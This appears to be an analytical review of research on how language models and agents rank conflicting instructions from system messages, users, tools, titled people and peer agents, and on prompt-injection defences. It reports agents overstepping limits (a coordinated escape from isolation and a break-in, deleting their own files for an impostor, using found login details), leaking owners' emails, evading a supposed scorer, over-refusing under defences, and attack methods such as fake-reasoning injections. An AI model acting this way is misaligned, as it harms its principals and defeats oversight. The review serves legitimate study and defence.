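| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
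| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

The first three columns of figures are for the short prompts. The models could follow these rules, so lack of ability explains little of the failure. Every model also had a strong bias toward lower case and toward answers with more sentences, regardless of which role had asked for them.

Models rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of answers, and in those answers it still followed the user's rule more often than the system's. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of answers. It almost never followed the user's rule in those, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training, but about half satisfied neither rule. Llama-70B's answers come closer to showing a failure to defer, but a model can notice that two rules conflict without recognizing which one ranks higher.

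### The CEO and the intern

Geng and colleagues then removed the roles and put both rules in a single user message, attributing them to people or sources of different standing. A CEO required one format and an intern the other, a paper in *Nature* recommended one and a personal blog the other, or 90% of experts backed one and a minority the other. The researchers varied the order of the rules and which one had the more authoritative source.

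To compare these cues with roles, they counted only answers that satisfied exactly one rule, and calculated how often it was the rule with the higher standing:

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

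Geng and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that social standing influences models more strongly than system and user roles do. Each rule took each position equally often, so a cue with no effect would score 50%. GPT-4o mini fits the conclusion well, because it showed almost no net preference between system and user but clearly favored the CEO, *Nature* and the majority. Qwen-7B scored 14.4% on system and user roles, which is a strong preference for the user's lower-ranked rule and further from 50% than its score on any social cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern over the CEO about two times in three, which is hard to explain as respect for authority.

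Social consensus is the only cue that worked as expected by a clear margin in all three models. The researchers tested social cues on only these three models, so the result is weak evidence about models in general.

### Inside a model that follows the user

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, using an enlarged set of the same conflicts. Zeng trained probes on the hidden state just before the model began its answer, to predict whether it would follow the higher-ranked rule, the lower-ranked rule or neither. The probes had an AUC above 0.89, and most of the information was present by about layer 10. The directions that predicted the outcome of system–user conflicts were quite different from those for social conflicts, but were similar across the three kinds of social conflict.

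Zeng also calculated how much each rule's words raised or lowered the score of the answer's first word. The two rules pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of system–user conflicts and 16.4% of majority–minority conflicts. Yet the system's rule contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases, while the majority's rule contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. An earlier abstract for *Who is In Charge?* reported opposition in 17% of system–user conflicts and concluded that the model detects such conflicts but lacks a stable rule for preferring the system.

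That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. The probes predict which rule will win, but they do not show that the model represents the system's rule as having more authority. Even a model that picked a winner at random would have to represent its choice before writing. Testing for authority would require measuring the perceived role of each rule and the outcome on the same prompts. Ye and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-20b and found that perceived role predicted the winner only moderately well, so the model may sometimes recognize the higher-ranked rule and still not follow it.

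Zeng then tried to use the model's tendency to follow majorities to make it follow the system message. The steering direction was the average hidden state in majority–minority conflicts minus the average in system–user conflicts. The test question was about the capital of China, with one role requiring an answer of fewer than five words and the other more than 30. Strong steering shortened the answer whether the request for a short one came from the system or the user.

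Zeng argues that the two kinds of conflict occupy unrelated directions inside the model, so subtracting one from the other leaves a general push to follow instructions, whoever gave them, rather than isolating respect for rank. But one question about word counts can't distinguish such a push from a direction that merely shortens answers, and a random change of equal size also shortened some answers.

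Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, had more success with the same model. They averaged the probe directions from four conflicts and steered along the result, which raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. Their best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, but a classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style reached 80%. Much of a probe's accuracy may therefore come from regularities in the conflicts themselves, such as models nearly always preferring lower case.

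Even this direction may not represent the system's authority, because part of its effect may be a push towards certain formats. In two of the four conflicts, it worked well when one particular format was in the system message and hardly at all when the formats were swapped.

### Have newer models solved it?

Most of this evidence concerns old models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B is both old and small. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 more recent configurations in July 2026 and found much better results. On average, models followed the system's rule over a user's conflicting instruction in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over conflicting text in a tool result in 69.6%.

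| Model | System over user | User over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

The objection about age is therefore largely right for the best closed models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer ones since, but it does not hold for every model deployed in 2026. A good average can also include poor results on tests that matter for agents. When the system message banned all tool calls and the user made a request that invited one, models obeyed the ban only 53% of the time on average.

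The two benchmarks also test different things. In many of McCauley and colleagues' conflicts, the system message forbids something and the user tries to get it anyway. Geng and colleagues' system message specifies a format, which a model might reasonably treat as a default that the user can change. When McCauley and colleagues strengthened the system's rule and told the model to ignore attempts to override it, average obedience rose from 78% to 93%. Some apparent disobedience probably occurs because the model misjudges how firm a rule is, even when it correctly identifies who wrote it.

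In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated a message's role from its position in the input and the words that identify its source, which usually accompany the role. They tested 14 open models in October 2026. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the same lines were in separate messages, that rate fell by 20 to 61 percentage points.

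This complicates a result from Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B followed a rule 29 points less often when the rule was in the system message than when it came first in a user message containing both rules. They class the model as "anti-hierarchy", but splitting the rules into two messages could have caused much of the drop, regardless of the messages' roles.

Laddha and colleagues' results also depend on the model family. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the ranking, and the role of the message containing the policy seems to affect whether these models follow it. When the policy came last, they followed it about 88% of the time if it was in the developer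 message, but only 54% to 63% of the time if it was labelled text in a user message.

But when the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 14 models followed an opening policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in a labelled user message. The role may not be the cause, because the system or developer message also contains the tool definitions, right beside the policy. Either way, an operator can't assume that the system message is the safest place for a rule about tools.

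### When the model can tell

Kariyappa and Suh came closest to testing whether a model disobeys a ranking it can recognise. They told Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to respond only in English, inserted some unrelated conversation, and then asked it to rewrite its last answer in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange, but never after eight. Yet when they asked the model whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length.

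So Gemma could identify the conflict and the ranking when asked. But the question drew attention to the rule, so Gemma may not have identified either while answering the French request. The result rules out ignorance of the ranking, but Gemma could have either overlooked the rule or disregarded it.

Kariyappa and Suh used the models' written reasoning to find where longer conversations went wrong. When the system's rule and the instruction that conflicted with it were close together, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed by resolving the conflict wrongly. As they moved apart, its reasoning increasingly failed to mention the system's rule. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly after its reasoning had reached the right decision. The category for wrongly resolved conflicts includes cases where the model credited an instruction to the wrong source, so it doesn't separate failures to recognize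 an instruction's source from failures to obey the higher-ranked instruction.

Written reasoning can also mislead researchers about what a model recognised. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that agents detected forged authority in 98.7% of trials and carried out the command in 99.3%. The automatic check for detection had mostly matched negated phrases. Two judges reread 150 responses and found none that they agreed had recognised the forgery.

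Stating the ranking outright also isolates deference, because the model doesn't have to work out anyone's role. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the model that the lower number wins. Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning switched on, followed the numbers in 95% of the replies that obeyed one of the instructions. The same model followed an operator's opening policy in only 37% of conflicts. It can apply a ranking, so its trouble with the system message must come mostly from failing to identify the message's source or from never having learned that the source outranks a user. Still, no model reliably kept even two numbered priorities in order in 95% of all usable replies.

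Making instructions easier to tell apart helps a little. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, found that 12 of 13 models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two were in different languages. The average gain was only three percentage points, which suggests that most remaining failures are not caused by models confusing the two instructions.

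### A chain of command from human writing

Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn about social rank from human-written training text, long before developers teach them about system and user roles. This remains an interpretation, because the researchers compared finished models and did not examine the training text.

This suggests that when the input doesn't specify who is in charge, a model may invent a chain of command based on patterns in human writing. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. In the shared-drive example, nothing shows the agent whether Tom can approve deletions. If he had signed his note "Tom, Finance Director", the agent might conclude that he can, because finance directors usually outrank bookkeepers. In that case, the agent would be inventing Tom's authority even though it had correctly identified him as the source.

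Newer models do respond to claims of authority, at least on questions of fact. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note saying that a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers, and notes that sounded more authoritative had more effect. In three families of open models, removing an internal direction linked to the source cut this compliance by 65 to 80 percentage points, while removing one linked to the user had much less effect. Deference to a source therefore seems partly separate from a general tendency to agree with the user. But believing a source is different from following its instructions, and a sensible reader would also give some weight to a verified source.

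The evidence from *Control Illusion* is also indirect. The prompts named the CEO and the intern, so the models didn't have to invent anyone's rank. Both demands arrived in the user's message, which gave the models some reason to think the user endorsed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the intern, which counts against any simple version of the hypothesis.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by leaving Tom's note in the folder and varying the title in his signature, using finance director, bookkeeper, intern and no title at all, with a system message that does not mention these posts. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should delete the files more often when the title is more senior, and its reasoning should sometimes mention a power to approve that appears nowhere in the input. If it deleted them equally often whatever the title, it would be obeying any plausible request. The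 researchers could then add a rule that only the intern may approve deletions. An agent that still obeyed the finance director would be following a hierarchy learned elsewhere over the one it had been given.

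## Whom does an agent obey among several people and other agents?

In the shared drive example, Maria was the agent's only user, and Tom could reach it only through a file. Suppose the firm now adds the agent to the office group chat, gives it an email address and connects it to a second agent that handles payroll. Maria asks the first agent to keep last year's draft invoices until the audit is over. An hour later, Tom asks it to delete them. The harness labels both messages as coming from the user, because the format has only one role for all the people who talk to the agent.

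To decide whose request counts, the agent needs to know who is responsible for the folder, whether Tom is Maria's manager, whether anyone may delete records before an audit, and whether the person posting under Tom's name really is Tom. The tag can't show these facts, and the published rankings don't supply them. OpenAI's 2025 rule that a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level makes sense when one user changes their mind. Read literally in a group chat, it would let Tom overrule Maria just by posting last. The harness could deliver chat messages as tool results instead, but then Maria's requests would have no authority either.

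The IT department could add the missing facts to the system message by naming who may approve what. The agent would still have to match those names to speakers, and the name beside a chat message is often just text the sender chose.

In one test from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent receives conflicting instructions from several simulated users and must list which it accepts and which it refuses. A correct answer puts the overall objective, such as company security, above personal side requests, and follows the person with more authority when two people disagree. These criteria can conflict, for instance when a director asks for a shortcut that breaks a security rule.

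Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study an agent that represents one principal while talking to another party, such as a vendor, whose interests may differ. Their benchmark has 75 conversations in which the other party probes for information and presses for concessions. An agent can fail by giving in or by becoming so guarded that it refuses its own principal's reasonable requests. Li and Shi keep the principal and the other party in separate channels, so the agent can distinguish them. In a group chat, it would also have to work out who its principal is.

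### Six agents and twenty researchers

The most detailed evidence about agents among many people comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study from a laboratory at Northeastern University. In February 2026, the team ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, an unrestricted shell and access to Discord, a group chat service. They could edit the text files that held their standing instructions and memories. Each had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

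OpenClaw's developers advise against letting several people use one agent or letting untrusted people communicate with it directly, so the experiment shows what can happen when somebody ignores that advice. It can't show how often things go wrong, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example, and they did not record every failed attempt.

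The agents' instructions named their owners, but the agents mostly obeyed anyone whose request did not look harmful. Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, listed directories, created files and transferred data at a researcher's request, though none of this served their owner. Another researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email and a tight deadline, then asked for a table of recent messages. Ash sent him details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Ash had identified him correctly but still gave him the owner's access, which is misjudged authority.

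An agent called Jarvis made a similar error while seeming careful. The team had planted private details in the mailbox of Jarvis's fictional owner. Jarvis refused to give a researcher the social security number contained in an email, but when he asked for the email itself, it sent the whole text, including the number and a bank account. It apparently reacted to how sensitive the request sounded, without considering whether the researcher should have access to the mailbox at all.

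In another case the agent, Ash, did mistake a researcher for its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to match Chris's. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the researcher's permanent user ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name. It followed orders to delete its memory and instruction files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but not on a service without reliable IDs.

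A person can also have a fair complaint against an agent without having the right to command it. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them objected, and rejected each remedy as too little. Ash removed names from its memory, showed him what it had changed, and finally agreed to leave the server and stop answering other people. Its owner then told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash gave its owner's word more weight as soon as he spoke, and agreed to stay, but it had already spent over an hour promising a stranger that it would leave, without waiting to hear from its owner.

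In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down, removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with other agents without being asked. It kept treating the document as the rules it had agreed to, even after the researcher changed them.

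Agents also influenced each other without an attacker's help. Doug had refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira had carried it out. When their owner reminded them both to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's and warned that the researcher was probing their file systems. Mira asked the owner for guidance, agreed with Doug, and announced that it would refuse such requests in future. This made Mira more cautious, at least in what it said, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in its memory files. A mistaken or compromised agent could persuade another to change its policy in the same way.

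### What the refusals show

The agents also refused many requests. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, even when a researcher presented it as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had disclosed private emails, refused to alter them on the server. One agent resisted more than 14 attempts to use invented settings and system tags to unlock forbidden answers, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

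Most of these requests would have been wrong whoever made them, so the refusals are better evidence that the agents recognised harm than that they kept track of who was in charge. Ash's comparison of user IDs is stronger evidence that an agent was tracking authority. The agents did worst when a request looked ordinary and the only problem was that the person asking had no right to make it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "stakeholder model", a stable picture of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else, and tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive.

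An agent can correctly refuse an impostor even when its way of checking is poor. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking Andy's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Each also took the other's agreement as further support. They dismissed every other proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain their trust.

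### Bosses and subordinates

If nobody tells an agent who has authority, it may fall back on what it has learned about human rank. The earlier tests with a CEO and an intern gave mixed results, but they put both people's demands into one message to one model. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) instead had models play both people in a conversation. They used 14 pairs of roles, such as a school principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef, and wrote about ten pairs of detailed characters for each pair of roles.

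In one experiment, an agent tried to change another agent's mind, starting from arguments in an existing collection of persuasive conversations. In another, it made requests that models are supposed to refuse, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke. The researchers ran each experiment both with the higher-ranking character speaking first and with the lower-ranking one speaking first, and GPT-5 judged the outcome.

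| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

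Superiors were more successful than subordinates in every comparison, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 for unsafe requests. These differences are small in absolute terms, but GPT-4.1 complied with superiors about 60% more often than with subordinates. Within a model family, larger models generally had smaller gaps.

Some of the gap may have other causes. Swapping the speakers changes both the requester's rank and the character the model plays when it answers. A model playing a teacher might be more obliging than one playing a principal, whoever was asking. Vijjini and colleagues could have checked this by having teachers make the same requests of other teachers. Human reviewers agreed with the GPT-5 judge only about 80% of the time. Random errors by the judge would hide a real gap, but a bias toward rating subordinates as compliant could create a false one. The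 figures also vary within the paper. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap in unsafe compliance is 2.1 points in the main results and 1.1 in a comparison of model sizes.

Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a "concerning trade-off", in which agents that handle human hierarchies realistically may also reproduce the dangers of deference. Vijjini and colleagues draw a looser connection, concluding that models show both realism and safety weaknesses. They call for stronger safeguards and better social reasoning.

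Their results don't show that a developer has to choose between realism and safety. One of their measures of realism was whether higher-ranking characters said "we" more and "I" less, as leaders do in studies of people. GPT-5 showed this pattern clearly and had the lowest rates of unsafe compliance. Qwen 2.5 7B did not show it at all, yet had the second-largest gap in compliance between superiors and subordinates.

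Prompting could also reduce the deference. When the researchers described the effect to GPT-5 and asked it to show none, it complied with 0.3% of superiors' unsafe requests. But superiors then also persuaded it only 1.8% of the time, and subordinates 1.6%. GPT-5 seems to have started resisting persuasion from everyone, which would make it hard to work with. Prompting changed the open models much less.

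Vijjini told Science News that the models are copying the dynamics of human conversations. Some of the experiments fit this explanation. In two model families, versions from an earlier and a later stage of post-training deferred about equally to rank, which suggests that the habit formed before the later stage.

A job title can also make one copy of a model defer to another copy of the same model. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett's (2026) master's thesis at Columbia University, pairs of models rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and then revised their own. When both were GPT-4.1 nano, the one labelled a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the one labelled a senior expert and team leader.

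The titles mattered less when one model was more capable. Paired with GPT-4.1 nano, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in about 78% of trials, whatever its title. When the older model had the senior title, both models deferred about 75% of the time. Barkett's labels combined rank with expertise, and giving weight to an expert's opinion is sensible. Neither experiment shows that an agent would let a senior colleague authorise something that its principal had forbidden.

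### Leaders nobody appointed

In the studies by Barkett and by Vijjini and colleagues, the researchers assigned the ranks. A group with no assigned leader might still produce one, but researchers use words such as "leader" and "hierarchy" for different things. An agent can have influence, meaning that others act on what it does or asks. It can have authority because a principal put it in charge. Or the others can believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is in charge.

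Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, studied only influence. Their three agents were small simulated robots, not language models, trained by reward to push a box past obstacles. The researchers calculated how much a slight change in one agent's state would change another agent's action (the size of ∂a_i/∂s_j, where a_i is the action of agent i and s_j is the state of agent j). They added up these dependencies to find which agent the others responded to most.

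A hierarchy in this sense appeared without anyone designing it. Which agent dominated depended on its position and on the stage of the task, such as pushing the box straight ahead or turning it. One agent dominated throughout under some starting conditions of the networks, while the dominant agent changed during the task under others. The robots had no language in which to represent a boss, so a pattern of influence can arise without any belief about who is in charge.

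Measures of leadership among language models can rest on equally little evidence. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of groups that must pool scattered information, uses incoming messages alone and counts an agent as a leader if it receives more than one and a half times the group's average. Groups with such a leader did not consistently do better. An agent might receive many messages because it gives good orders or because it holds a fact that everyone needs.

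In other experiments, researchers create the post of leader and observe who fills it. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five models decide how much money to put into a shared pot, and let some groups elect a manager who could punish and reward. Groups made up of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, though the rules of the game gave that manager real authority. In groups without a manager, average cooperation rose from 59% to 92% when members could send public messages.

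The largest case of agents leading without being appointed happened outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and about 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

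About ten hours after the message board began, a new agent took over the notes of the agent that had started it, decided to delegate, and sent hundreds of assignments. Nobody had put any agent in charge, and no human attacker was directing them. While the new agent was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it, sometimes through several other agents. Agents also introduced commands such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared equipment. Many respected these commands, but one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

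*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the agents with people who organise themselves after a disaster. Simon calls the result an emergent hierarchy, meaning only that some agents came to direct others for a time. He finds no evidence of stable rank or of any power to enforce orders. He writes that the coordinator issued "a large share" of the assignments, which is rather strong wording for 10%. Even the published figures may overstate the coordination, since Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warn that this could have exaggerated it. Simon found no documented division of roles in an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a neglected wiki.

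The influence was real, but it came with no authority from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have taken their peers' requests as instructions. One researcher told them that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents, which could explain this. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances on the test, then tried to delay. Its reasoning included the line "We should obey collective," and it apparently went ahead after pressure from another agent. By contrast, the subagent that refused to post a review for Fable 5.1 had recognised that a peer can't give the user's consent.

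### People and approvals that do not exist

Agents can also be wrong about who exists. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), an agent that ran a shop cited a nonexistent person at its partner company. Fable 5.1 similarly made up a name for the user who had supposedly praised it. An invented person should be easier to detect than an invented message from a real one, because checking a staff list is enough. But an agent's colleagues may not have such a list, particularly if the person supposedly works for another company.

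In the Northeastern experiment, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. A researcher, hoping to start an endless conversation, had asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, but had told Flux nothing about a second copy. Discord returned Flux's messages to it marked with its own user ID. Flux began to post its source code publicly so that the two copies could compare. Ash correctly explained the mistake but did not step in, and Flux worked it out after about six minutes. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it attributes its own approval to the user, except that Flux attributed its words to a peer.

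The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly concluded from a research paper about the test that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the answer in a forbidden way. A scorer did exist, but OpenAI had not set it up to read transcripts. The agents repeated the claim to one another and spent days trying to get around the supposed check. As Simon points out, their agreement added no evidence, because they had all taken the belief from the same paper or from each other. They coordinated quite well while acting on a false belief, so good coordination doesn't show that a group is right about who is judging it or what it may do.

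Some agents also treated the message board as able to grant permission. One obtained login details for a cloud service and noted in its reasoning that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the login details. It concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The board was real, and other agents did observe the holds posted there, but it was only a place where agents left messages. No principal had given it the power to approve anything, so the agent was mistaken in treating its peers' rules, which it had read correctly, as authorisation.

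The agents noticed that anyone could post under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not that this agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

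Researchers could distinguish influence from belief in authority by running a group of identical agents with no leader and recording whose requests the others carry out. At several points, they would ask each agent, in a separate copy of its conversation, who may approve a particular action and who gave them that power. An agent that followed a peer but said nobody had appointed that peer would be responding to influence alone. An agent would have invented a chain of command if it said the group had an appointed leader, or if it named a manager outside the group who appeared nowhere in its input.

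## Do prompt injection defences help models tell who is speaking?

A model may resist a prompt injection without having worked out where the command came from. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send a file of secrets to an outside address, and the agent ignores the instruction. Ye and colleagues argue that one of two mechanisms must be responsible. One is role perception, in which the agent identifies the page as tool output and treats everything on it as data. The other is attack memorisation, in which the agent has learned in training that requests for secret files are a common attack and refuses because this request looks like one.

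An agent can stop a familiar attack either through role perception, which means ignoring the command because of where it came from, or by noticing that the command resembles past attacks. Only role perception should also stop a new attack, because it doesn't depend on the wording. If the agent relies on resemblance, an attacker can keep rewording the command until it no longer resembles past attacks.

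This matters even when there is no attacker. Tom's note in the shared drive mentions no secrets and no outside address, so an agent that only recognises attacks may well follow it and delete the files. Memorisation can also cause the opposite error. If Maria herself asked the agent to copy a file of passwords to the firm's backup server, it might refuse because her request resembles a theft.

Researchers can therefore tell the mechanisms apart by putting the same words under a user tag and under a tool tag. In the study of 42 models described earlier, Claude Opus 5 passed a small test of this kind but often failed when the tool result imitated the start of a user's turn.

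Ye and colleagues think that current defences rely on memorisation. They point out that models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks are still fooled by skilled human attackers and by adaptive attacks, which revise the injected text according to how the target responds. The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

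Ye and colleagues also tried their fake reasoning on agents that were summarising a web page. On its own, a fake user command to upload a file of secrets succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. The injected text was still under a tool tag, so a model that had refused because of the tag should have refused again.

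That is good evidence that the tag alone was not protecting these models, but it doesn't prove that they had memorised the plain attack. A model might recognise that a fake user command came from the tool result and still mistake fake reasoning for its own. An agent can also resist in a way that neither mechanism covers, by asking whether an action serves the user's request. Summarising a page never requires uploading a file of secrets, whoever suggests it. To make this check, the agent has to know what its user asked for, but it doesn't need to know who wrote the suggestion or whether it has seen the trick before.

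### What suspicion costs

An agent could defeat most injections by ignoring any text in a tool result that looks like a request, but it would be close to useless because users often want it to follow such text. Installation guides list commands to run, invoices contain payment instructions, and error messages include suggested fixes.

Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary documents, so false alarms can outnumber caught attacks even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one tool result in 10,000 contained an injection, and an agent caught every injection but wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean results, it would raise about ten false alarms for each real attack.

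Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how this suspicion develops. Developers usually harden an agent by collecting successful attacks and retraining it on them. The agent can learn to quit whenever its data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. A separate detection tool can have the same effect. PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including any information the agent needed from it. Under one attack on the small model Qwen3-4B, the agent protected by PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

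Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH also found that collecting more attacks can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions against three attacks they had not been trained on. Against the most damaging of these, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

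Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded. But the larger collection did worse in three of their four set-ups. Their explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording it. The model then sees thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others. This is what one would expect if the retraining taught the model to recognise attacks. If it had learned to ignore commands in tool results, the variety of the attacks should have mattered much less.

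The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on a public set of agent tasks. Attackers who could rewrite an injection about 250 times exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more injection-free tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%, so an agent can become safer without completing fewer ordinary tasks. However, the training taught it to judge actions, so it may be no better at telling who is speaking.

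### Training a model to ignore the data

Other defences try to teach the model the difference between instructions and data. In StruQ, proposed in 2024 by Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, the harness puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate channels, with reserved tokens marking where each begins. A filter deletes those tokens from the data, so that text in a document can't fake the end of the data channel and the start of a new instruction. The researchers also trained the model on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer did not follow it.

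The filter prevents attackers from forging the reserved tokens, but they can still write "new message from the user" in ordinary words. Resistance to that depends on the training, which rewards the model for ignoring the extra instruction, whatever cue it uses to do so. If extra instructions usually come at the end of the data, or have nothing to do with the task, the model can learn to ignore instructions with those features. Ye and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) showing that training which always pairs the same role with the same kind of task can teach a shortcut that bypasses role perception.

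SecAlign, which Chen and another group of colleagues proposed later in 2024, shows the model a bad answer as well as a good one. Each training example has an input x containing an injected instruction, a preferred answer y⁺ that does what the developer asked, and a rejected answer y⁻ that obeys the injection. Training minimises the loss

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

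Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training, β controls how far the two models may differ, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the frozen copy. This gives a clearer signal than StruQ, which only shows the model what to do. But the formula has no term for who wrote the instruction, so here too the model can use any clue that separates the good answers from the bad ones.

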